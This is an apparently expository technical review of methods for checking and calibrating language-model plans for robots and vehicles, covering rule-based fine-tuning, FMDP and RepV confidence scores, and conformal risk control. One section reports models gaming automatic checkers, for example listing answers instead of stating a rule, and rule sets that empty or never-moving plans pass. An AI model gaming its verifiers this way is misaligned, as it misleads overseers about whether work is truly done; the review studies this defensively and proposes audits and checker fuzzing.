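The 2023 fine-tuning work by Yang and colleagues used more rules and a different training signal. They sampled several plans per driving task from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and checked each plan against 15 driving rules. They then paired plans for the same task and labelled the plan that satisfied more rules as preferred. They collected about 3,000 such pairs and trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other.

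The share of rules that the plans satisfied rose from 60 percent to above 90 percent, and it also rose on tasks that were not in the training data. If the average plan satisfies 90 percent of 15 rules, the pass rate, meaning the share of plans that satisfy every rule, could still be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. It would be 0 if every plan broke one or two rules, and 90 percent if a tenth of the plans broke all 15 and the rest passed. If each rule had an independent 90 percent chance of being satisfied, the pass rate would be 21 percent. The binomial bound doesn't apply to the share of rules satisfied, because the 15 verdicts on one plan are not independent trials.

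Counting satisfied rules also gives every rule equal weight. A vehicle that never moves satisfies at least 12 of the 15 rules, or 80 percent, because most of them forbid some movement or require a stop. Only three rules require it to move, two when the light turns green and one at a clear stop sign. A parked vehicle therefore scores higher than the average plan that Llama 2 wrote before fine-tuning. The published examples show that the fine-tuned model did not simply learn to park, but a rising average alone could not have ruled that out.

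Yang and colleagues also used Carla, a driving simulator, to run and record plans the model produced before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five rules, a larger share of the recordings satisfied the rule after fine-tuning, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from their hand-built environment models. But they checked the recordings against the same rules they used in training, so this test could not reveal a missing or badly written rule. Two of the five are response rules, which require the vehicle to stop at some point after a pedestrian or a stop sign appears. No recording can refute these rules, because the vehicle might still stop after the recording ends. Their percentages therefore depend on how the researchers treated recordings that ended before the vehicle had stopped.

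### How far the improvement carries over

*LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a later method from a team with some of the same members, rewrites the model's prompt and leaves the model unchanged. One language model turns the share of broken rules into written criticism, which the system uses to revise the instructions to the planning model, GPT-4o. The team tuned the prompts on an outdoor robot and then tried them on an indoor robot and a robot arm, with 20 tasks for each. The scores below are again shares of satisfied rules, although the paper's abstract calls them success rates.

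| Method | Outdoor robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules listed in the prompt | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning, as in the 2023 work | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| LAD-VF | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning beat a plain list of rules on all three robots, but by much less on the new ones. The comparison between fine-tuning and LAD-VF is less certain. The paper prints only one rule for the arm, so the scores of 0.75 and 0.85 presumably mean 15 and 17 passes in 20 tasks, a difference of two. Their intervals, 0.51 to 0.91 and 0.62 to 0.97, overlap. For the indoor robot, the paper prints two rules, and the scores match 25 and 35 satisfied rules out of 40, a clearer difference.

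Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change of setting in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They trained a small model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, on plans from ten planning domains and then used VAL's verdicts as rewards. The model received +1 for a plan that reached the goal, +0.1 for a valid plan that did not, −0.1 for an action that was impossible at that point, and 0 for a plan that VAL could not parse. On new problems from the ten training domains, 78.1 percent of its plans were valid and reached the goal, but none of its plans did so on 500 problems from two other domains.

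If the 500 problems were a random sample from those two domains, the true rate there would be below 0.6 percent with 95 percent confidence. The result is much weaker evidence about other domains, because only two were tested. No plans passed when Belcamino and colleagues trained the model only on example plans either, so the reward did not cause the failure, though it did not fix it. The failed plans were mostly well formed and seldom attempted an impossible action. They looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal, so a check for rule violations alone might well have passed many of them.

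Fan and colleagues describe their results as "cross-domain", but they trained the model on all four test domains, so their test measures performance on new problems in familiar domains. They also report that their models outperform much larger commercial ones. On the constrained test problems, the commercial model was GPT-5 Nano, a small model from 2025, which passed 18 percent in Blocksworld and 94 percent in Grippers. For a separate comparison with classical planning software, the researchers chose problems too hard for their own models, and GPT-5.2 solved all 48 in each of these two domains without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may therefore matter most for a robot that has to run a small model on its own hardware.

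### Better plans, or plans that suit the checker

An example from the 2023 work shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2's plan for a left turn was to wait for the green arrow, then for oncoming traffic to clear, then turn. It failed one rule, which forbids turning without a green arrow while other cars are near, because the arrow could go out while the vehicle waited for traffic. After fine-tuning, the plan was to stop if the arrow is not green and turn if it is. This plan passes all 15 rules but no longer mentions oncoming traffic.

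The new plan fixes the original fault because the vehicle now checks the arrow just before turning. It is also sensible if oncoming drivers always have a red light when the arrow is green and obey it. But another of the 15 rules forbids turning while a car is coming from the left, and the plan does not check for one. It can pass only because the environment model contains no such car during a green arrow. None of the 15 rules forbids a left turn while a pedestrian is crossing. The pedestrian rule requires only that the vehicle stop at some later point, so further training on these rules would not favor plans that check for pedestrians before turning left.

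Yang and colleagues accept some overfitting to the driving domain and argue that it makes compliance with critical rules more certain. That would be reasonable if the rules covered everything that matters, but in their 2024 work they clearly do not. All three training rules and all three rules for the robot dog are prohibitions, so an empty program satisfies all six. The training set contained every kind of program that passed, so only the model's tendency to attempt the task kept empty programs out of it.

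Fan and colleagues designed a reward that closes this gap by also scoring whether a plan reaches its goal. It puts each plan into one of five classes, from worst to best: unreadable, breaks a safety constraint, attempts an impossible action, misses the goal, or succeeds. A plan in a better class always gets a higher reward, so a plan that does nothing scores above one that breaks a constraint but below one that succeeds.

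Within the two classes for violations, a plan gets a higher reward the later its first violation occurs. Fan and colleagues divide the step of that violation by the length of a known correct solution, so if the solution has 20 steps, a two-step plan that fails at its second step gets 2/20 for progress. Dividing by the plan's own length would give it the full score for progress. A model could still gain a little by moving a block back and forth before the violation, but the fixed order of the classes limits this gain.

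On other tasks, models have exploited gaps in automatic checks. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles that required finding a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed each train's direction instead of stating a rule. Models without this training, such as GPT-4o, did not do this. None of the robot studies above ran a comparable test.

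Researchers disagree about how much of a model's gaming of the checker comes from training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which training still works despite a checker's mistakes and any gaming was already present in the base model, and another in which training amplifies the gaming. The kind of mistake probably matters a great deal. A missing driving rule rewards the same bad plan every time, which makes that plan much easier for a model to learn than if the errors were random, since random errors reward different bad plans each time and partly cancel out.

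The pass rate can't show which of these has happened, since a plan that exploits a gap counts as a pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this problem with a fixed, imperfect checker and finds that the average reward can rise while the share of correct answers falls. In its experiments, using independent audits of the answers to correct the training reduced gaming and increased correctness. To audit robot plans, a person could read a random sample of those that pass, or the engineer could check plans against rules kept out of training. The robot dog's rules come close to such a test, but the first is the outdoor robot's pedestrian rule with "navigate" in place of "publish velocity".

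Looking for gaps in the rules takes less effort before training than after. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the checker, or feeding it many unusual inputs to find bad answers that it accepts. An engineer with a set of driving rules could start with an empty program, a plan that never moves the vehicle, and a plan that turns without looking for pedestrians. If any of these scores well, that points to a missing rule.

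Plans can pass through loopholes in a checker even when the checker is not used in training. In *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes and repairs plans while the robot is planning, and VAL's feedback determines which candidates are kept. The model's weights never change, so it cannot learn a loophole permanently, but the search can still find one, as can repeated attempts after a failed check. The system also checks the robot's path against limits on speed and distance learned from recorded human driving, whereas the constraints in SafeGen-LLM apply only to the discrete states of a plan.

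## A probability for one plan from the model's own confidence

A pass rate gives every plan from a model the same probability of passing. FMDP, the method of Bhatt and colleagues, scores each plan separately, so a robot can run some plans and withhold others without a model check at the junction. FMDP prompts the language model for its confidence that its plan obeys the rules, then compares that confidence with the scores of earlier plans that passed a check.

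### How FMDP scores a plan

The robot sends the model a camera image and a task, and the model writes a plan. The model then gets a second prompt that lists the rules, and it must answer "Y" or "N" to whether the plan satisfies them. The model assigns a probability to every word or letter that could come next, and its probability for "Y" (the softmax score) is the confidence *c*. The prompt printed in the paper lists only two rules, in English, while the model checker uses ten formulas. The two rules are to yield to pedestrians and not to move forward or turn left at a red light. If the experiments used that prompt, *c* reflects the model's confidence about far fewer rules than the final score covers.

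Calibration happens before the robot is deployed:

1. The model writes a plan for each calibration image and task, and gives its confidence *c*.
2. Software converts each plan into a plan model, and a model checker tests it against the rules.
3. For each plan that passes, the software records the value 1 − *c*. It ignores the plans that fail.
4. The engineer estimates a probability density *f* from the recorded values.

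A new plan with confidence *c* gets the score

u = ∫₀ᶜ f(x) dx,

which is the share of recorded values that are no larger than *c*. Bhatt and colleagues call this a "decision uncertainty score", although a higher score means more certainty. They disregard plans with a confidence below 0.5, and the robot runs a plan only if *u* reaches a threshold, 0.7 in their main experiment.

In terms of confidences, *u* is the share of passing calibration plans with a confidence of at least 1 − *c*, because a recorded value is at most *c* exactly when its plan's confidence is at least 1 − *c*. Suppose ten calibration plans passed, with confidences 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. For a new plan with *c* = 0.7, the cutoff is 0.3. Nine of the ten confidences are above it, so *u* = 0.9.

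Doing all this in advance is meant to save time, because computing *u* takes the same short time however many rules there are, unlike a model check. Bhatt and colleagues report no run times for either, and the saving is doubtful for their own plan models. Each of these is a chain of a few states with a single trace, and a program can evaluate a formula on such a trace in time proportional to the product of their lengths. For the five-state left-turn plan and ten short rules, that is a few hundred elementary steps, whereas the "Y or N" query runs a neural network with seven billion parameters. The method is more likely to save time when plans have to be checked against a large environment model.

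### Results on 50 driving scenes

Bhatt and colleagues tested FMDP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that reads images and text. The calibration set had 400 images from the Carla simulator, each with a random task such as a U-turn at a stop sign. The test set had 50 real scenes from their ground robot and from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. They fine-tuned the model on plans that passed the check for simulated scenes, once with all the images and once without those in which the robot was unsure what it saw. In every row of the table, the robot could take another picture if it was unsure.

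| Planning model | Average score *u* | Measured compliance | Standard deviation of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA before fine-tuning | 0.306 | 0.316 | 0.180 |
| Fine-tuned, all images | 0.931 | 0.933 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned, unclear images left out | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.025 |

The average scores are close to the measured compliance in all three rows. The last model wrote four plans that broke a rule in the 50 scenes, and all four scored below 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 would have kept the robot from running them, reducing the violation rate from 8 percent to zero.

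Four violations in 50 plans is a compliance rate of 0.92, but Bhatt and colleagues report 0.959 and don't explain the difference. The higher figure may be an average over repeated runs, since it comes with a standard deviation. The 95 percent interval for 46 compliant plans out of 50 is 0.81 to 0.98, which includes both rates.

None of the executed plans violated a rule, but the true violation rate could still be several percent. The robot ran at most 46 plans, and the 95 percent upper limit on the violation rate after 46 successes is 1 − 0.05^(1/46), or 6.3 percent. If the threshold also stopped some plans that would have passed, the robot ran fewer and the limit is higher. If the average score of 0.955 covers the same 50 plans, at most seven scored below the threshold of 0.7, because the scores add up to about 2.25 less than a perfect 50 and each plan below 0.7 accounts for more than 0.3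 of that shortfall. In that case the robot ran at least 43 plans, and the upper limit is between 6.3 and 6.7 percent.

The same calculation supports the method in one respect, because withholding seven of the 50 plans at random would catch all four violating ones only about once in 6,600 tries. In this test, at least, the model was less confident about the plans that broke the rules than about those that complied.

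A second experiment, in Carla, varied the threshold for the fine-tuned model.

| Threshold | Objects identified correctly | Extra pictures per scene | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.294 | 0.857 |
| 0.6 | not reported | 0.529 | 0.904 |
| 0.7 | 0.842 | 1.176 | 0.959 |
| 0.8 | not reported | 2.117 | 0.967 |
| 0.9 | 0.947 | 3.647 | 0.981 |

From the first row to the last, the share of violations falls from 14.3 to 1.9 percent, and the robot takes about twelve times as many extra pictures. Bhatt and colleagues raised the perception and plan thresholds together, so the improvement could come from clearer pictures, from withholding doubtful plans, or from both. They don't report how many plans the robot withheld at each setting, which an engineer would need to know to choose a setting.

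### What the score measures

Bhatt and colleagues define *u* as an estimate of the probability that the plan satisfies every rule. In their conference slides, they go further and describe a score of 0.7 as "at least 70% probability that the plan satisfies the specifications". Neither interpretation is justified, because the plans that fail don't affect the calculation.

In the example, ten calibration plans passed. Suppose the calibration set also contained 90 plans that failed, nine with the same confidence as each passing plan. Then only one plan in ten would pass at each level of confidence. But the failed plans don't change the recorded values, so a new plan with *c* = 0.7 would still score 0.9, although its chance of passing would be 10 percent.

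Conformal prediction does guarantee something about these scores. *If a new plan passes*, its confidence will probably be above the cutoff, because most passing plans were. FMDP treats this as the probability that a plan above the cutoff passes. Bayes' rule connects the two. For a cutoff *t*,

P(pass | c ≥ t) = P(c ≥ t | pass) × P(pass) / P(c ≥ t).

With *t* = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.9, which is 0.1. FMDP computes only the first factor.

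*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the other two factors in a question-answering method that lets a language model decline to answer. The method multiplies a lower bound on the share of correct answers that clear the cutoff by the share of calibration answers that were correct, then divides by an upper bound on the share of all answers that clear the cutoff. This formula treats the observed share of correct answers as the exact probability, which is reasonable only for a large calibration set. Across six sets of questions, an average of 75 percent of the answers the method let through were correct.

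The published derivation of FMDP also has a mismatch between its target and its calibration set. The target is the probability that a plan satisfies *all* the rules, but the formula for the calibration set keeps every plan that satisfies *some* rule. Taken literally, that condition excludes no plans, because the "done" state makes every converted plan satisfy F ¬wait. The model checker would then have no effect on the score. This is probably a slip, and the examples here assume that "all" was meant.

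The proof also sets the cutoff from the new plan's own confidence (c* = c) and derives the error rate from that cutoff. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds for every error rate fixed without looking at the new plan, but it need not hold for a rate chosen to fit that plan.

The proof then wrongly concludes that, with this cutoff, the prediction set contains only the new plan. The set contains every plan with a confidence of at least 1 − *c*, and the model can give any number of plans a confidence of 0.9 because it judges each one separately. The conclusion would be correct for a set of *answers*. The probabilities of "Y" and "N" add up to at most 1, so if *c* is above 0.5, "Y" is the only answer with a probability above 1 − *c*.

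A sounder version treats the verdict as a label to predict. Every calibration plan, passing or failing, gets a nonconformity score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct verdict. In the example with 100 plans, if "N" gets whatever probability "Y" does not, the threshold for a 90 percent guarantee is the 91st smallest score, which is 0.9. A new plan with *c* = 0.7 then gets the set {Y, N}, which means the model's confidence isn't enough to decide the verdict.

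Even this version doesn't give the probability that an accepted plan passes. A plan with *c* = 0.95 gets the set {Y}, yet only one in ten such plans passes. The 90 percent guarantee still holds, because these mistakes affect only nine of the 100 plans.

### Why matching averages are not enough

In Bhatt and colleagues' results, the average score was within 0.01 of the measured compliance for all three models. This seems to answer the criticism, but it is a weak test of scores for single plans. Giving every plan a score of 0.959 would have matched the last model's compliance exactly without helping anyone decide which plans to run.

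The average score also doesn't depend on how many plans fail. It equals the probability that the confidences of a random test plan and a random passing calibration plan add up to at least 1. In the ten-plan example, new plans with the same spread of confidences have an average score of 0.92, whether all of them pass or only a tenth do. The match in the experiment therefore reflects how confident LLaVA happened to be. Fine-tuning on passing plans may have raised both its confidence and its compliance.

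A direct test would group the test plans by score and compare each group's average score with its pass rate. Fifty scenes with four violations are too few for that.

The threshold of 0.7 may have had no effect of its own. Any plan with a confidence of at least 0.5 gets a score no lower than the share of passing calibration plans that also reached 0.5. In the ten-plan example that share is 0.8, so no such plan can score below 0.7. The high average score after fine-tuning suggests that the real share was also above 0.7. In that case, the four plans that the robot withheld all had a confidence below 0.5, so the model gave them a higher probability of breaking the rules than of following them. An engineer could then get the same result by asking the model for a yes or no, without calibration.

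Newer models may be much better at judging plans, as GPT-5 was in Ramani and colleagues' test. That would make their confidence more useful for ranking plans, but *u* still wouldn't be a probability of compliance.

### Calibrations that use the failures

FMDP's calibration already produces the data for a better estimate, because the model checker passes or fails every plan. The engineer only has to keep the failures. Since *u* never falls as *c* rises, using *c* directly loses no information.

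The simplest method groups the checked plans by confidence range and applies the binomial bounds for pass rates to each group. The numbers below are invented and describe a calibration set of 400 plans, of which 54 fail.

| Confidence | Plans | Passed | Pass rate | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 200 | 196 | 98% | 95.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 83.6% |
| below 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 51.3% |

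If the model gives a new plan a confidence of 0.93, the engineer can report with 95 percent confidence that at least 95.5 percent of plans in the range containing 0.93 pass. The engineer must choose the ranges before looking at the verdicts. Each bound has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one of the three is wrong can approach 15 percent. Narrower ranges describe a single plan better but contain fewer plans, which lowers the bounds.

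### A cap on accepting violating plans

An engineer may care mainly about how often a violating plan gets through. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, give a way to limit this for any classifier that produces a score. Applied to plans, it uses only the *n* calibration plans that failed. The engineer sorts their confidences from lowest to highest and lets the robot run a new plan only if its confidence is above the *k*-th. The probability that the robot would accept more than a share α of violating plans is then at most

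Σ from j = k to n of C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The engineer takes the smallest *k* for which this sum is no more than an accepted risk, say 5 percent.

With the 54 failing plans in the table and a cap of 10 percent, *k* is 53, so the robot runs a plan only if the model is more confident in it than in at least 53 of the 54. A cap of 5 percent needs at least 59 failing plans, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is 0.05 or less. The last model in Bhatt and colleagues' experiment broke a rule in 8 percent of scenes. At that rate, 400 calibration plans would include about 32 failures, and the engineer would have to check about 740 plans to collect 59.

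In a simulation by Tong and colleagues with 1,000 data sets, choosing the threshold without the formula, so that 5 percent of the failing calibration plans got through, kept the true rate below 5 percent only about half the time. Cross-validation, which tests each threshold on held-out data, did no better.

The probability that an executed plan complies also depends on what share of the model's plans violate the rules, so a cap on false acceptance does not determine it. Suppose the robot accepts 5 percent of violating plans and 80 percent of passing ones. If 8 percent of all plans are violating, about 0.5 percent of the plans the robot runs will be violating, but that figure rises to 12 percent if 68 percent of all plans are violating, as with LLaVA before fine-tuning.

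### A limit on harm per request

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss, provided that a stricter setting never increases the loss. Here a plan has loss 1 if the robot runs it and it breaks a rule, and 0 otherwise. Raising the confidence threshold never increases this loss, so the method applies. The engineer chooses the lowest threshold that meets the criterion Wang and colleagues use for translated formulas, with failing plans in place of wrong formulas and *n* counting all calibration plans.

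With 400 plans and α = 0.05, at most 19 failing plans may pass the threshold. In the invented data, 14 failing plans have a confidence of 0.7 or more, so the threshold can be a little below 0.7. With α = 0.02, at most seven may pass, which puts the threshold between 0.7 and 0.9.

The method guarantees that the probability of a new plan being both executed and in violation is at most α. The threshold rule adds 1 to the count of accepted failures to allow for the worst case, in which the robot runs the new plan and the plan violates the rules. The chosen threshold is therefore at least as strict as the one the engineer would have chosen with the new plan's verdict included. With that second threshold, the average loss over all *n* + 1 plans is at most α. Exchangeability makes the new plan equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is also at most α. A stricter threshold cannot increase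 the loss, so the bound holds for the chosen threshold too.

As with translated formulas, the limit doesn't apply to the error rate among accepted plans. At a threshold of 0.7, the robot would run 300 of the 400 plans, and 14 of those 300 would break a rule. That is 3.5 percent of all plans but 4.7 percent of the plans it runs. Xu and colleagues make the same objection to using risk control for question answering.

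Conformal risk control can't directly limit the share of violations among executed plans, because a higher threshold may remove more good plans than bad ones and so increase that share. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if a stricter setting can increase the loss, their algorithm may miss its target by almost any amount.

Two papers from 2026 relax this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) divides the original proof into two parts. The condition on the loss makes the algorithm stable, and stability produces the guarantee, so a procedure that is stable for another reason can also have a guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers a choice among *m* fixed thresholds and shows that the risk exceeds its target by an amount on the order of √(log m / n). For 20 thresholds and 400 plans, that expression is 0.087, larger than a target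 of 0.05. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 30,000 plans, up to a constant factor. A calibration set that large is conceivable because model checking removes the need to label plans by hand.

*Conformal Alignment* (2024) offers another option when a robot receives many plans at once. It gives each model output a p-value, which is small if few bad calibration outputs looked as good. It then selects outputs with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for limiting the expected share of mistakes among selected items. This could suit a warehouse that plans a night's deliveries in one batch. For a single plan, the expected share of mistakes is the probability that the plan is selected and bad, which conformal risk control already limits.

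### Evidence from translated formulas

Wang and colleagues ran the closest published test of how much the choice of calibration method matters, although on translations of instructions rather than plans. They set two acceptance thresholds from the same scores and data, one with the quantile used in ordinary conformal prediction and the other with conformal risk control. GPT-5.2 translated the instructions into signal temporal logic and got 42 to 55 percent of them wrong, depending on instruction length. With the quantile threshold, the risk exceeded the limit in 13 of 18 settings. With risk control, it never exceeded the limit by more than sampling error. For the longest instructions and a limit of 5 percent, the quantile threshold accepted a wrong formula in 48.5 percent of cases and risk control in 1.2 percent.

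They repeated the comparison with a fine-tuned translator for a spatial logic, whose error rate was 4 to 31 percent. This time the quantile threshold exceeded the limit in only two of 18 settings. An unsuitable calibration can therefore look safe when the underlying model makes few mistakes. The same may be true of FMDP, whose threshold Bhatt and colleagues tested on real scenes only after fine-tuning had reduced violations to 8 percent.

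How many plans the robot can run depends on how well the model's confidence separates good plans from bad. For a model with error rate *p* and a limit of α, Wang and colleagues give the best possible acceptance rate as 1 − p + α (or 1, if that is smaller), and the rate for an uninformative score as α/p. If 8 percent of plans violate the rules and the limit is 2 percent, a robot could meet the limit while running 94 percent of its plans with a perfect score, but only 25 percent with an uninformative one.

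Tied scores can also make low risk limits unachievable. One of Wang and colleagues' scores measures how far five translations of the same instruction agree, so it takes only a few different values. It ranked formulas slightly better than their back-translation score did, but so many wrong formulas shared the best value that no risk limit below 27 percent was achievable. The back-translation score allowed limits down to 5.8 percent. A language model that is 99.9 percent sure of nearly every plan would create the same problem.

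### From the simulator to the street

All of these guarantees assume that new plans come from the same distribution as the calibration plans. Bhatt and colleagues calibrated in a simulator and tested on real scenes. To support the assumption, they plot the quantiles of confidence scores from the two settings against each other. The points lie close to the diagonal, which they take as confirmation that the simulated and real images are identically distributed.

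The scores in that plot come from CLIP, the vision encoder, and measure its confidence about the objects in an image. They contain no information about the language model's confidence in its plans. The plot also includes only objects that CLIP identified correctly, so it would look the same if CLIP made twice as many mistakes in the street but had the same confidence in its correct identifications.

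The robot's behaviour may also make deployment differ from calibration. In deployment, the robot retakes pictures until the perception score reaches the threshold, so the model plans mostly from clear images. The published calibration procedure does not include this step.

A relevant comparison would show the confidences of passing and failing plans separately in both settings, and whether plans with the same confidence pass equally often. Which of these matters depends on the calibration method. If the street produces more low-confidence plans, pass rates by confidence range remain valid as long as plans at each confidence pass as often as before. A cap based on failing plans remains valid when more plans fail, as long as the model is no more confident in the failures than before. Either change can invalidate the limit from conformal risk control.

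The engineer can avoid much of this uncertainty by recalibrating on real scenes. The robot would save each image, plan and confidence during the day, including for plans it withheld, and the model checker could check the plans overnight. The list of objects in each scene would still come from the robot's camera, so the check would also miss any pedestrian the camera missed.

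## Other calibrated guarantees: learned plan representations and sets of candidate actions

FMDP prompts a language model to judge whether a plan obeys the rules and turns its confidence in "yes" into a score. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, ask a similar question, then estimate the probability that the answer is right. Other researchers have the robot choose each action from a list and ask a person for help when several actions look plausible. They guarantee a success rate over whole missions.

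### How RepV checks a language model's judgement

Yang and colleagues trained RepV on 400 Python programs for driving tasks such as turning left or parking. It works in five steps:

1. A language model called the interpreter reads a program and a rule in English, such as "Let pedestrians pass first." It decides whether the program complies and explains why.
2. During training, a model checker tests the program against a formula for the same rule. The interpreter's judgement counts as right if the two verdicts match.
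3. An embedding model converts the program and the explanation into a list of 1,536 numbers. A small neural network, the projector, reduces this list to a point in a ten-dimensional space. Training moves the points for right judgements away from the points for wrong ones.
4. For a new program, RepV finds the group that its point falls into. It keeps the interpreter's verdict if the point is among the right judgements and reverses the verdict if it is among the wrong ones.
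5. The distance from the point to the nearer group's centre gives a probability that this final verdict is correct.

The interpreter was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. A RepV verdict takes about 2.5 seconds, while the model checker takes less than 0.1 seconds per program. The checker is also more reliable but needs a formula for the rule, so RepV is mainly useful for rules without one.

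Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" if the interpreter and the checker agree about it. A program that drives at pedestrians therefore counts as "safe" if the interpreter correctly reports the violation, and a harmless program counts as "unsafe" if the interpreter wrongly reports a violation.

Agreement with the checker is a good target only if the formula matches the English rule. One of the five training formulas forbids moving forward or turning left on the step after a red light, but its English versions include "Wait for the green light before moving." A program that turns right on red satisfies the formula but breaks this English rule. If the interpreter classifies the program as noncompliant, training treats that correct answer as wrong and teaches RepV to reverse it.

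The formula for "Do not remain stopped if the road is clear" has a similar problem, because it begins with F ("eventually") when the English rule means G ("always"). If F applies to the whole "if … then" statement, a single step with a pedestrian in view makes the formula true. A robot that stops for one pedestrian and never moves again would then satisfy it.

### Testing the theorem behind the probability

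Suppose the new point is at distance *d* from the nearer centre. Theorem 1 gives the probability that the verdict is correct as

1 − (1 − F(d)) × P(other group) / P(distance ≤ d).

Here P(other group) is the share of calibration samples in the group whose centre is farther from the new point, and P(distance ≤ d) is the share of all calibration samples that lie within *d* of the nearer centre.

The definition of F describes two different functions. The first is the cumulative distribution of distances from correctly classified samples to their own centre, which rises with *d*. The definition then gives a formula for the probability that a sample from the opposite group lies beyond *d*, which falls as *d* grows.

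The proof works only with the falling function, for which 1 − F(d) is the share of the other group that lies within *d*. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is then the share of samples within *d* that come from the other group, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share that come from the nearer group.

An invented calibration set shows the difference. Of 400 samples, 120 belong to the nearer group and 280 to the other. Within a distance of 1.1 from the nearer centre there are 100 samples, 97 of them from the nearer group. The falling function gives the correct share:

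1 − (3/280 × 0.7) / 0.25 = 0.97.

The rising function gives 0.46. For a point with only ten samples nearer the centre, all from the right group, it gives −24.7, which cannot be a probability.

Yang and colleagues describe a calibration that computes distances only for samples on which the interpreter and checker agreed. The theorem also needs the distances from samples in the opposite group to the same centre. An implementer who left these out would repeat FMDP's mistake of ignoring the failures.

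Even with the correct function, the result averages over every sample within *d*, including those near the centre that are easy to classify. Suppose 90 of the 100 samples within 1.1 of the centre lie within 1.0, and all 90 belong to the nearer group. The three samples from the other group are then among the ten between 1.0 and 1.1, so for a new point at 1.1, 70 percent is a better estimate than 97 percent.

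The main published example is a borderline case of this kind. The interpreter decided that a program for crossing an intersection broke the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians", although its explanation began "It partially meets the rule." The program's point was 1.10 from the centre of the wrong judgements and 1.25 from the centre of the right ones. RepV reversed the verdict and assigned a probability of 0.971, from which Yang and colleagues conclude that the plan has a 97.1 percent chance of satisfying the rule. The checker confirmed that the plan satisfies it, but the 0.971 was calculated from samples that include some much closer to the centre than this one.

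An engineer can get a better estimate by grouping calibration samples by distance, just as plans can be grouped by confidence. The binomial bounds then account for sampling error, which the theorem leaves out. For 97 correct verdicts in 100, the 95 percent lower bound is 92.4 percent.

### Rules that never had a formula

The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Yang and colleagues calibrated on the same 15 English rules they used for training, three wordings of each of five formulas. Their 15 test rules for driving are new wordings of those five formulas, so the driving results show only that RepV can handle paraphrases.

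Tests on a robot dog and a drone use five formulas that were not in the training set, including one that limits the drone's landing speed. RepV agreed with the checker at least 90 percent of the time on these robots, and at least 95 percent of the time for the driving simulator and a wheeled robot with the same tasks. Each test used 40 plans and five rules. The projector receives the program and the explanation but not the rule, and Yang and colleagues suggest that it mainly learns how the interpreter reasons. This could explain why RepV works on new robots, but it also means that RepV needs recalibration whenever the interpreter changes.

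All of these test rules still had a formula, because the researchers needed one to score the answers. A rule like "Don't startle anyone" has no formula, so a checker can't give a verdict and the theorem's probability is undefined. The probability could be defined using the formula an expert would write, but rules without a formula are probably vaguer than those in the calibration set. To get a meaningful probability for them, an engineer would have to ask people to judge a sample of plans and calibrate on their answers.

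It is also hard to tell how much the projector contributes to the accuracy, because Yang and colleagues don't report how often o1-mini was right without it. They do report that RepV was up to 15 percent more accurate than two baselines. One was GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model from 2025, and the other was a neural network that received an embedding of the plan, apparently without the rule. Yang and colleagues also don't compare the stated probabilities with how often verdicts with each probability were correct.

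One published plan raises doubts about those probabilities. Yang and colleagues report that a program for the robot dog satisfies all the English rules, with probabilities above 90 percent. One of the dog's three formulas forbids the dog from stopping on the step after it sees no obstacle. The printed program breaks that formula because it stops the dog at the end of each leg of its route, whether or not there is an obstacle. Either RepV assigned a high probability of compliance to a program that doesn't comply, or the check treated these stops differently.

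A more accurate interpreter would make it harder to locate the centre of the group of wrong judgements. If it were wrong about only 1 percent of plans, 400 calibration samples would include about four wrong judgements, which is too few.

### Using RepV's verdicts for training

Yang and colleagues also used RepV to choose training data for the planning model. They compared four ways of fine-tuning it.

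| Training data | Samples | Steps until results settled |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 400 | 1,000 |
| Plans the interpreter was confident about | 150 | 270 |
| Plans that RepV judged compliant with probability 0.8 or more | 150 | 175 |
| Pairs of plans ranked by RepV | 200 | 120 |

The two methods that used RepV beat the others by 10 to 20 percent in compliance, as measured by the model checker on 160 test plans across four robots. If each robot had 40 plans, a ten-point difference for one robot is four plans.

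The comparison leaves out the most obvious alternative, fine-tuning on plans that pass the model checker. The training rules had formulas and each check took a fraction of a second, so RepV's estimates were not needed for those rules. An engineer who followed the printed definition of the filter would keep every plan with a high probability of a *correct verdict*, including plans that RepV confidently judges to be violations. The description of the experiment correctly limits the filter to compliant plans.

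### Asking for help when several actions look right

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) presents KnowNo, which builds a conformal prediction set for a robot's next action, much as ConformalNL2LTL does for the next symbol of a formula. If the set contains one action, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks a person.

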